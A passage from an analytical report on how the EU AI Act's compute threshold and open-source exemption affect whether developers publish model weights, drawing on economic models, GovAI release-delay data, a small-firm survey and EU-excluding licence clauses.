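A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have all of the systemic-risk duties. Below that threshold, it has none unless the Commission designates the model. Crossing the threshold adds slightly more burden for an open developer than for a closed one, because the open developer also loses its exemption.

The easiest response is to train a little less. A developer who planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations can cut the run by about 10% and probably lose very little capability. A developer who planned to use 5 × 10^25 would have to cut it by 80%, which would defeat the purpose of the project. If developers respond to this incentive, open models should cluster just below the threshold, with a gap just above it and little effect further up. Developers' estimates of training compute need only be accurate to within 30%, so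 a cautious developer would aim for about 7.7 × 10^24.

A developer can also keep its largest model closed and publish smaller ones. The counting rules make this easier when the smaller model is distilled, meaning that it learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, because they leave out the computation used to train the parent. They do count the computation used to generate training data with the parent, unless the data is publicly accessible.

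Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 4.2 × 10^24 operations. A larger model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, using about two operations per parameter for each token.

- If the developer uses everything that the larger model writes, this adds 8 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 5.0 × 10^24.
- If it keeps only the best tenth, the larger model has to write 10 trillion tokens. This adds 8 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

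The first version is well below the threshold and the second is above it, though both are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text. Publishing the synthetic data might bring the second version back under the threshold. In either case, the developer could have used any amount of computation to train the larger model.

It is hard to tell when a company holds back its largest model because of legal duties. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that Meta planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2 but hadn't decided whether to publish the more capable 1.3. Legal duties could explain Meta's hesitation, but so could a desire to sell access to its best model.

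### Contesting the classification

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model doesn't belong in the upper tier. The developer has to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

The provider's most promising argument is that its model isn't among the most capable. The Commission compares it with the most advanced models at the time, so the argument for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations gets stronger as the most advanced models improve. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

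The duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's argument, they end when the provider hears of the decision. If it rejects the argument, they have applied since the model met the threshold. An open developer therefore has a reason to wait for the decision before releasing the weights, since it can't recall them if it loses. Even after accepting the argument, the Commission can reopen the case if the facts change substantially, or later designate the model on other grounds.

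The threshold may change, which gives developers another reason to wait. Zacherl and the other experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold and create a fast way to contest it. The research group Epoch AI had counted 25 models above the threshold by February 2025, according to Osborne.

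France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, though tens more models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would help open developers behind the frontier more than any change to the exemption, because it would move their models back into the tier where the exemption applies.

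### Whether keeping a model in-house avoids the duties

A developer might try to avoid the duties by not releasing a model, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

However, the Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly enough to include using a model internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban would probably be covered, while one that used it only for experiments might not be.

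Lawyers haven't settled when the EU AI Act covers internal use of a model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and considers objections, including the complicated exception for scientific research and development. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) returned to the question after the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model meant only for internal research had "the broadest confirmed role". The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

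How the Act classifies a large model kept in-house matters to a developer who uses it to train smaller ones for publication. If the large model counts as research, the developer could avoid the systemic-risk duties and claim the exemption for the smaller models. If it counts as essential to a product, the duties apply to it even though nobody outside the company can use it. The classification doesn't affect a choice between publishing a model's weights and offering the same model through an API, because the Act covers both.

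### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Neither law exempts open models. Both put their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also requires these developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, so they are less likely to avoid duties by keeping a model in-house than they would be in the EU. A small company or non-profit that gives away a frontier model would escape the heaviest duties under the revenue test, but the EU's systemic-risk duties would apply to it regardless of revenue.

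## What a formal economic model predicts

A developer cares about the cost of complying with the law, but also about what it can earn from an open model and from a closed one. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) model both in a single game in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. One firm makes a general-purpose model, a second firm fine-tunes it for a particular use, and the law imposes lighter duties on models that count as open. The conference version appeared at NeurIPS as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

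The game covers exemptions like the one in the EU AI Act. It does not include duties that apply to both open and closed models, but a small change to the mathematics can add them.

### The two firms and their payoffs

The regulator moves first, announcing how open a model must be to avoid a legal cost and how large that cost is. The model's maker and the fine-tuner then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the maker decides how open the model will be, and finally the fine-tuner decides how much to improve it.

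Openness runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the maker doesn't release the model at all. Closed models, which people can use only on the maker's servers, score just above 0. Models with downloadable weights score higher, and a score of 1 means that the weights, code and data are all public with no restrictions on use.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α0 | Performance of the base model |
| α1 | Performance after fine-tuning, which also equals the revenue from sales |
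| ω | Openness, chosen by the maker |
| θ | Openness a model needs to qualify for the exemption |
| p | Legal cost to the maker if ω is below θ |
| δ | Maker's share of sales revenue if the model is closed |
| ε | Maker's reputational gain from a fully open model, per unit of revenue |
| c | Cost of running the model, per unit of performance |

The maker's payoff is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α1 − α0ω − cα1(1 − ω) − p

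where the maker pays p only if ω < θ. The fine-tuner's payoff is

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α1 − (α1 − α0)²/ω − cα1ω

As the maker opens the model, the maker gains reputation but loses sales income, because people who can download a model don't have to pay for access. The maker also pays α0ω to document the release and manage its risks, and this cost is higher for a better model. The cost of running the model shifts from the maker to the fine-tuner, who has to host it.

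The squared term is the fine-tuner's cost of improving the model. Each further improvement costs more than the last, but the term is divided by ω, so every improvement costs less on a more open model. On a closed model, improvement costs so much that the fine-tuner leaves performance at α0.

### When opening up beats staying closed

Suppose the maker is choosing between keeping the model closed and opening it just enough to qualify. If it stays closed, ω is almost 0 and it earns

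(δ − c)α1 − p

If it opens up to the threshold, it avoids p and earns

[εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α1 − α0θ − cα1(1 − θ)

Opening up is at least as good when the second amount is no smaller than the first. The terms δα1 and cα1 are in both, so they drop out, and the condition becomes

p ≥ θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

The right-hand side is the net cost of opening the model, which equals lost sales income plus the cost of the release, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on hosting. It's proportional to θ because the maker gives up more under a stricter threshold.

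Take δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.5. If α0 and α1 are both 1, the legal cost has to be at least

0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) × 1 = 0.67

If both are 5, the legal cost has to be at least 3.35. Since revenue equals α1, the legal cost in each case would have to equal at least 67% of the model's revenue. Documentation is very unlikely to cost that much. The required cost also increases with performance, so an exemption that saves every developer the same amount has less influence on the developers of better models.

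This calculation holds δ and α1 fixed, but in the full game both respond to the law, which matters a lot here. At p = 0.67 the maker of the first model would lose 0.18 whether or not it opened the model, so it would rather not release it. It would leave the market once p passed 0.49, and no legal cost would lead it to open the model.

To stay in the market, the developer would have to bargain for a larger share of the revenue. If it got all the revenue (δ = 1), the p needed for it to open the model would rise to 0.92, but both options would then earn it 0.07. The fine-tuner would also improve the half-open model by about 12%, and the extra revenue would bring the required p back down to about 0.85.

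### Gains, transfers and losses

With a weak base model, the right rule can make both firms better off. Qiu and colleagues give an example with α0 = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1:

| | No regulation | θ = 0.6, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | almost 0 | 0.6 |
| Maker's bargained share, δ | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Performance after fine-tuning | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Maker's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Fine-tuner's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

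The firms need a law to reach an outcome they both prefer because they agree on δ before the maker chooses how open to be. If the fine-tuner accepted δ = 0.97 with no law in place, the maker could keep the model closed and earn 0.092, leaving the fine-tuner with 0.003. The fine-tuner foresees this and won't agree. A legal cost of 0.05 reduces the maker's payoff from staying closed to 0.042, so the fine-tuner can trust the maker to open the model.

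This result doesn't carry over easily to the EU. At an openness of 0.6, the maker in the example still collects 39% of the sales revenue, but the Act denies the exemption to a provider who charges for access. If the maker lost that income and gained only reputation, opening up would leave it with a net loss of about 0.044. It would have to replace the income from a source the Act allows, such as optional support.

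When the base model is strong, an effective rule mostly benefits the fine-tuner at the maker's expense. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta, which gave up licensing revenue on Llama while other developers built models such as Vicuna and Alpaca on it. In their example, α0 is 1, and the firms earn 0.492 and 0.491 without regulation. Setting θ = 0.5 and p = 1 in their formulas gives the maker about 0.11 and the fine-tuner about 0.53. The fine-tuner gains less than a tenth of what the maker loses, so the two firms' combined earnings fall.

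A badly set rule helps neither firm. If the regulator raises θ from 0.5 to 0.6 in the same example, the maker can't cover its costs even with δ = 1 and leaves the market. If θ is 0.9 and p only 0.3, the maker keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and the two firms split the loss through their bargain, about 0.15 each. Qiu and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to spend money enforcing thresholds that nobody will try to meet, and to scale the penalty to features such as the model's performance.

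### Adding duties that apply to open models too

In the game, a maker that reaches the threshold pays no legal cost. That roughly fits the EU's exemption, but not the systemic-risk tier, where providers of open models also have duties. The extension that follows is not from Qiu and colleagues.

Let s_closed be the legal cost of a closed release and s_open the legal cost of an open one. Subtracting each from the matching payoff changes the condition for opening up to

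s_closed − s_open ≥ θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

The original condition is the special case where s_closed = p and s_open = 0. Only the difference between the two costs matters, so duties that cost the same for open and closed release cancel out. The copyright policy and training-data summary might be such duties.

To see what this means for a developer inclined to publish, suppose it would earn 10 from an open release and 8 from a closed one before legal costs:

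| s_closed | s_open | Payoff if closed | Payoff if open | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | Open |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Open |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Closed |
| 12 | 12 | −4 | −2 | Leave the market |

The third row is the case critics of frontier rules have in mind. The AI Frontiers opinion piece *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that compliance standards above the legal thresholds come mainly from the practices of closed developers, which puts open models at a disadvantage. In the EU, the gap between the two costs depends mostly on what the model can do, and s_open is effectively infinite if the risk is acceptable only because of safeguards that can be removed.

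The fourth row shows how equal duties can reduce the number of open models without making any developer prefer a closed release. A developer leaves when the duties cost more than its best option earns, so those that earn the least leave first. A non-profit laboratory that gives away a very large model is at greater risk of leaving than a company that sells access to one.

Duties that cost less than the table suggests should also be enough to make a developer leave the EU. A maker that leaves the market in the game gives up all its income, while a real developer that avoids the EU keeps its income from everywhere else. It only has to compare the cost of the duties with what it gains from Europe, which for a free download may be little more than reputation and some future customers.

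Equal duties cancel out exactly only if δ, the maker's share of the revenue, stays the same. A maker with new legal costs would probably bargain for a larger share, which would make staying closed more attractive. Equal duties could therefore lead some developers to favour staying closed slightly more.

### How far to trust the predictions

Qiu and colleagues chose the values of ε, δ and c to explore the game and did not estimate them from data. The game can therefore show that an exemption could work, and under what conditions, but not whether saving $50,000 in paperwork would change anyone's mind.

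The paper compares one of its predictions with real releases: better models should be less open, even without regulation. In the paper's data, the early open model Pythia has a rating of 893 from users comparing chatbots, and none of its components are closed. Google's Gemini has a rating of 1380, and 92% of its components are closed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, DeepSeek v3 matched the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about six months after Sonnet's release.

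The data contain some mistakes, such as listing Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as closed although anyone could download their weights. Correcting this wouldn't change the gap at the top. The larger problem is that the comparison doesn't involve the law. It supports the idea that developers have more to lose by giving away a better model, which would be true with or without an exemption.

The model's use of a single openness scale, θ, is another weak point. Qiu and colleagues rank models with public code and data above those with only public weights, and rank models free from use restrictions highest. The Act's exemption requires public weights and a free licence but not public code or data, so it doesn't correspond to any single value of θ. A developer could move up the scale by publishing its training data under a restrictive licence and be no closer to qualifying for the exemption.

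The economic model also includes only one developer. In reality, a rival's free model limits what a developer can charge for a similar closed one, so the developer would lose less income by publishing its weights. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest modelling competition among several developers. They also note that firms might aim for the threshold simply because they expect their competitors to meet it.

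Finally, the game treats openness as beneficial and leaves out harm to third parties. That harm is the only reason for a systemic-risk tier, so the game can't be used to judge whether the benefits of the tier's duties outweigh the loss of openness.

### What other formal models add

Companies probably have more reason to publish weights than the reputational gain ε. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, fitted a model to data from Hugging Face and developers' documentation and found that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, the rest of the motive is that a company can use what it learns from others' work on its model to improve the next one.

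The method assumes that companies choose the level of openness that benefits them most, and it attributes any openness that short-run benefits can't explain to long-run ones. If a company published weights by mistake or on principle, the method would overestimate the long-run benefits. But if the estimate is even roughly right, strategic considerations matter much more than a one-off saving on documentation.

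*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a rival and lets the developer set its price as well as its openness. According to Qiu and colleagues, an earlier version found that intermediate openness could leave everyone worse off than no openness, because the first firms to fine-tune a model held back their effort in order to compete with later ones. The November 2026 version has a different structure, in which a customer builds a product on one developer's model and a rival model arrives later. Experience with the first model gives the customer a reason to stay, while openness makes it easier to switch.

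Intermediate openness is now a way to keep the customer. In one of their numerical examples, openness can be at most 1.5, and the results depend on how much the customer learns from using the first model:

- When learning has a strength of 0.1, the developer chooses full openness, charges a high fee and lets the customer go.
- At 0.2, it cuts openness to about 0.33 to stop the customer from leaving.
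- At 0.25, it lowers its fee, which encourages use and builds experience, and can afford an openness of about 1.29.

A law requiring full openness can lower total welfare in this model. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it stops offering the low fee. At a learning strength of 0.26, the customer's initial work on adapting the model falls by about 42%, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". With these numbers, it occurs only at learning strengths between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they consider. The AI Act doesn't require openness, and Xu and colleagues leave out compliance costs and safety benefits, so their result bears on the exemption only indirectly. It does suggest that a developer might respond to a rule by changing its prices rather than its release policy.

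Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, three of the researchers behind the openness game, also built a version about safety. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), found that a weak safety standard that applies only to fine-tuners can make the final product less safe. For example, suppose the model's maker and the fine-tuner each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2. If the law requires the fine-tuner to bring the total to at least 1.8, the maker can add nothing and leave all the work to the fine-tuner. This raises the maker's payoff from 1.5 to 1.8, but total safety falls to 1.8.

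Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard for fine-tuners alone can backfire, but that suitable standards for both the original provider and the fine-tuner could avoid this and even benefit both firms. The EU's rules for AI models put most of the burden on the original provider, so they don't create a weak standard for fine-tuners alone. But neither firm in this game chooses whether to publish weights, so the game can't show whether placing the burden on the provider discourages open release.

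*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models harm from misuse directly. It compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, taking into account who would get a similar capability anyway. At the baseline values, if an AI model is withheld, sophisticated attackers still have a 61% chance of having a substitute within a year, against 50% for defenders. Publishing the model would therefore add more to defenders' expected capability, if it is equally useful to both groups. Publication would also help casual attackers, who have few other ways to get a similar capability, and it could not be reversed. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions.

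That comparison is about what is best for society, but Commey also describes a private laboratory that weighs its profit against the share of the harm it has to bear. Fines and safety duties would tend to increase that share, which would discourage open release most for models where publishing the weights adds the most harm, and hardly at all where it adds none.

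## What release records show about delays in the EU and UK

A developer that finds a market's rules too burdensome can launch there later or stay away. Launch dates are public, so outsiders can spot late or missing launches more easily than they can find out why a company kept its weights private. The broadest record is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It found that about one model release in nine reached the EU later than the United States or never arrived. It attributed most of these cases to data protection law and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

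### 375 releases by four companies

The researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared the models' availability in the EU and the UK with that in the US. Where a model was late or missing, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing releases, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
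| Late or missing releases, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days for one model's web app | None |

Of 375 releases, 11% is about 41 and 7% is about 26. The total of 67 is close to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers assessed, so they probably counted each market separately. A model that reached both the EU and the UK late would then count as two cases. Across both markets, 9% of the 750 possible releases were delayed or never happened.

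These percentages combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived. GovAI's summary of the study gives no minimum length for a delay and no rule for when a missing model counts as a non-release, so it isn't clear how much access Europe lost.

The length of a delay also depends on what counts as a release. The 71-day delay in the table, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, affected only the web app. Developers in the EU could use the model through the API on the same day as developers in the US.

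Claude 3 Opus was then the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. That was the only time the EU had to wait for the index's leading model, and the UK never did. Most delays therefore affected models that weren't the best available, although a customer might still have wanted one for its price or a particular feature.

### What caused the delays

GovAI's researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. In nine others they pointed to something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The summary doesn't explain why the remaining three are in neither group. Perhaps the public evidence was too thin to choose a main cause. If regulation caused all three, its share would rise only to 87%.

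A more serious worry is that some of the 56 attributions could be wrong. Public sources often rely on the company's own statements, and a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it. Blaming regulation also makes a company look better than admitting that its product is unfinished. But 22 of the 56 attributions would have to be wrong before regulation's share fell to half, so regulation was probably the main cause overall. Identifying which law was responsible is harder, because a company can complain about European rules without naming one.

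The researchers think the main obstacle was data protection law, which in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and especially how it applies to training on personal data. Text collected from the web contains many names, opinions and details of people's lives, and for years developers couldn't be sure when they were allowed to train on it. Ireland's regulator has been particularly important because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) reports that the regulator monitored the release of several AI assistants that relied on EU users' data and opened an inquiry into Google's use of such data to develop its PaLM 2 model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, began working towards a common interpretation for AI training only after ChatGPT's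 launch.

Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text models. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK the following January, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025). The AI Act probably does not fully explain the delay, because the UK has no such law.

Data protection law could encourage either open or closed release. The rules on training data apply before a developer decides how to release the model, so they don't obviously favour either choice. The rules on storing users' conversations burden a company that hosts a model, but not one that only offers a download. But people have some rights to have their data corrected or erased, and a developer can't change copies of a model on other people's machines.

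In mid-2026, Markeviciute reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering changes to make the data protection rules more workable for AI development. She also warned that the EU's review of its copyright rules could create new obstacles. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told her that policymakers should take delays into account when they write AI rules.

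### Open and closed models in the GovAI figures

These figures don't show whether European law delays or prevents the release of open models more than closed ones. GovAI's summary breaks them down by company and by market but doesn't report open and closed models separately. Meta had the highest rate of late and missing releases, and for most of the period it was the best known of the four companies for publishing weights. But the company figures don't separate open models from closed ones either, because Meta, Google and OpenAI have each released both kinds.

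Meta also differs from the other three in ways unrelated to weights. It owns Facebook and Instagram, whose users' posts are valuable training data and a concern for data protection regulators. Some of its Llama licences also deny rights to people and companies in the EU. If the researchers counted such a licence as a non-release, Meta's 26% includes weights that anyone could download but European companies weren't allowed to use.

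Even a full breakdown would not show whether a law led companies to keep model weights private, which is the decision that matters most here. A law could end open release at all four companies without adding any delays to the dataset. If a company responded to the AI Act by keeping a model's weights private and selling access through an API, and the API opened everywhere on the same day, the dataset would record an on-time release, just as it would if the company had published the weights.

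GovAI measured delay relative to the US, so the dataset would also miss a company that held back its American launch until it was ready for Europe. A model released three months late everywhere would show no delay.

### What the EU–UK comparison can show

The UK kept its version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act, so in principle its delay rate shows what the EU's would have been without the Act. The two rates differ by 4 percentage points, or about 15 releases over eight years.

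GovAI's researchers attribute that difference to data protection law, which the EU enforced more aggressively and clarified more slowly than the UK. The AI Act's duties on models can't explain most of it, because they began only in August 2025. If the researchers are right, how regulators applied similar laws noticeably affected release dates. Developers may likewise respond less to the AI Act's text than to how the Commission uses its powers.

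Several other differences between the two markets make the comparison less reliable:

- The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms that companies often blame for late launches. Its effects could look like those of the AI Act.
- A developer that launches in English first can serve the UK immediately but not most of the EU, which has 24 official languages.
- The EU has more than six times as many people as the UK, so complying with its rules is worth more to a developer.
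- A company may plan a single launch for the whole of Europe, in which case an EU rule would delay the British release as well and the comparison would understate the rule's effect.

The same law might have different effects in the EU and the UK because their markets differ in size. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that companies might leave the UK if it imposed requirements they didn't already meet. The risk would be smaller for requirements they already meet to sell in the EU.

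Meta alone could also account for much of the difference. Its rate was 11 points higher in the EU than in the UK. If Meta made a fifth of the 375 releases, which is an assumption, it would contribute 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 points, more than half of the overall 4-point difference. In that case, the difference may reflect Meta's products and its relations with regulators more than European law in general.

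A better test would ask whether the difference between the EU and the UK grew once the model duties began:

estimated effect = (EU rate − UK rate after August 2025) − (EU rate − UK rate before)

This removes the effect of constant differences between the two markets, such as language or population. The study gives a partial answer. In the first five months of 2026, no public release by the four companies reached either market late, so the difference in late releases was zero, compared with 4 points over the whole eight years. If the Act had caused delays, the difference should have grown after the duties began, but it seems to have shrunk.

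GovAI's researchers report that delays had generally been falling over time. They suggest this was because the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The EU had more delays to begin with, so it had more to gain from both changes. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that the AI Act sped up releases, and it could obscure a small effect of the Act.

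### How much ten months can rule out

The model duties applied for only ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission couldn't impose fines in any of them. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could still create barriers.

Some rough arithmetic suggests how much weight the good record of early 2026 can bear. The four companies averaged about four releases a month over the whole period, or 20 in five months. If each release still had an 11% chance of reaching the EU late, and the chances were independent, the probability of no delays would be

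0.89^20 ≈ 10%

At 40 releases, which may be closer to the recent pace, it would be about 1%. So the old rate had probably fallen. But suppose the AI Act delayed 3% of releases and nothing else delayed any. The probability of seeing no delays would then be

0.97^20 ≈ 54%

for 20 releases and about 30% for 40. Five months without a delay is good evidence against a large effect on these companies' launch dates and weak evidence against a small one.

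The choice of companies limits the result further. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are large American firms with legal departments and a lot of European revenue to protect. They can spread the cost of compliance over many customers. The study covers no Chinese laboratories, European companies or research institutes, although these publish many of the best-known open-weight models. A small laboratory that gives its models away might respond differently.

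### When American rules cut off access

Europeans can also lose access to a model because of American law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide, the US government ordered the company to bar every foreign national from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

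*Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

As a condition of the return, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the US government, which can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's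 request. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch".

GovAI's data ends in May 2026, before the order, but its researchers mention the episode and suggest that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. Their measure wouldn't have detected the suspension, though, because Americans lost access to the models too.

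The measure also leaves out models that a company offers only to selected organisations, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, which appeared in early 2026. None of the three counted as a public release withheld from Europe, since most Americans couldn't use them either. Europeans could still be at a disadvantage if fewer of them were selected. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that in May the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos while OpenAI discussed access to a cybersecurity model with the Commission.

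The suspension worked because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A European company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. According to Tech Policy Press, open-weight models have so far avoided US export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. A 2025 US framework for controlling model weights explicitly excluded open-weight models, along with closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The law on hosted models is less settled. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

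European customers therefore have a new reason to prefer open weights, while American developers have less reason to supply them. Publishing a model would protect it from a later export order, but the developer would give up much of the income that the order threatened. And since a government can't recall published weights, it has more reason to examine a model before release.

### A survey of small technology firms

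A survey published in October 2025 by the trade group ACT | The App Association seems to show a much larger problem than GovAI's count does. The polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 small and medium-sized technology companies in the EU, the UK and the US. Six in ten of the European firms reported delayed access to frontier models.

| | EU and UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Firms actively using AI | 50% | 62% |
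| Developers whose own launches regulation had delayed | 58% | 44% |
| Firms reporting cost savings from AI | 85% | 91% |
| Median cost reduction | 8.9% | 10.7% |

The survey and GovAI's study are consistent, because the survey counts firms and the study counts releases, and a single late model can affect thousands of companies. But the survey relies on respondents' own views of what counts as a frontier model and a delay. One member quoted in the report, for example, complains about waiting for Apple Intelligence, a set of features on Apple's devices, and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a computer.

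The US has no federal law like the AI Act, yet 44% of developers there also said that regulation had delayed their launches. The 14-point gap between them and European developers is a better guide to the extra burden in Europe than the full 58%. More than a third of European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that 60% had made no such changes, and that data handling and safety checks were behind most of the changes that were made.

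The association estimates that delays cost the average European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. The larger part of this is savings that firms would have made if the models had arrived on time. For a 12-month delay, the calculation is

$1.75 million in operating costs × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $312,000

The four fractions are the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, the share of savings that depend on the delayed models, and the share that firms can't recover through workarounds. The formula leaves out how much a firm saves, so it treats AI as if it could eliminate all of a firm's operating costs. The median saving in the survey was 8.9%. Multiplying by 0.089 reduces the loss to about $28,000 for a 12-month delay and $7,000 for a three-month one. Adding the association's separate estimate of lost revenue, $31,000 to $62,000, gives a total of roughly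 $38,000 to $90,000. That is still substantial for a small company, but it's less than half of the published figure at either end of the range.

The association represents small technology firms. Its report asks for lighter compliance rules and faster access to frontier models, and criticises the Digital Markets Act, which restricts large platforms. The association's interest in the findings may have affected which questions TechnoMetrica asked and which results the report emphasised, though it doesn't make the responses false.

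The survey can't isolate the effect of the AI Act. It combines British and EU firms, which rules out the comparison that makes GovAI's study useful, and it came out only two months after the model duties began. The report also doesn't separate hosted models from open-weight ones. A start-up that waited six months for an American chatbot would report delayed access even if it had run a downloaded model in the meantime. If anything, late access to hosted models should increase European demand for open weights. Whether developers then publish more open-weight models depends on costs and income, which the survey didn't cover.

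## Licences that exclude the EU

A company can publish a model's weights for anyone to download but deny Europeans the right to use them. Meta began doing this in September 2024 with the Llama models that handle images, and Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, did it with many of its Hunyuan models. Meta's restriction is much narrower than the ban on Llama that some commentators have described. Tencent's covers nearly everything a European might do with a model.

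### Meta's clause on image-capable models

Llama 3.2 came out on 25 September 2024. It included two small text-only models and two larger multimodal models, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, that took both text and images as input.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants "worldwide" rights to all the Llama 3.2 models. However, a separate *Use Policy*, which the licence incorporates, grants no rights in the multimodal models to individuals "domiciled in" the EU or companies with their "principal place of business" there. This restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains one of the models.

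What matters is where the developer is based, not where the model runs. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* goes through several cases:

| Who wants to build with the multimodal models? | Does Meta allow it? |
|---|---|
| A company based in the EU | No |
| A person living in the EU, for their own purposes | No |
| A person living in the EU who works for a company based elsewhere | Yes, as part of that job |
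| The EU office of a company based elsewhere | Yes |
| A company based elsewhere that sells its product in the EU | Yes |
| A company based elsewhere with an affiliate in the EU | Yes, but the EU affiliate can't take part |

Under Meta's terms, a start-up in Berlin had no right to build an app on Llama 3.2 90B, but a competitor in Boston could build one and sell it in Berlin. The clause restricted European developers more than European consumers. Axios had reported two months earlier that Meta's plans could also keep non-EU companies from selling such products in Europe, but the final terms allow those sales.

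The clause doesn't cover text-only models. The Llama 3.2 licence names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for people in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, so Meta expected to have European licensees. The clause also appears in the policy for Llama 3.3, whose 70-billion-parameter model can't process images. When the user ptrdvn asked about this on Hugging Face, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's Llama team confirmed that the model was text-only.

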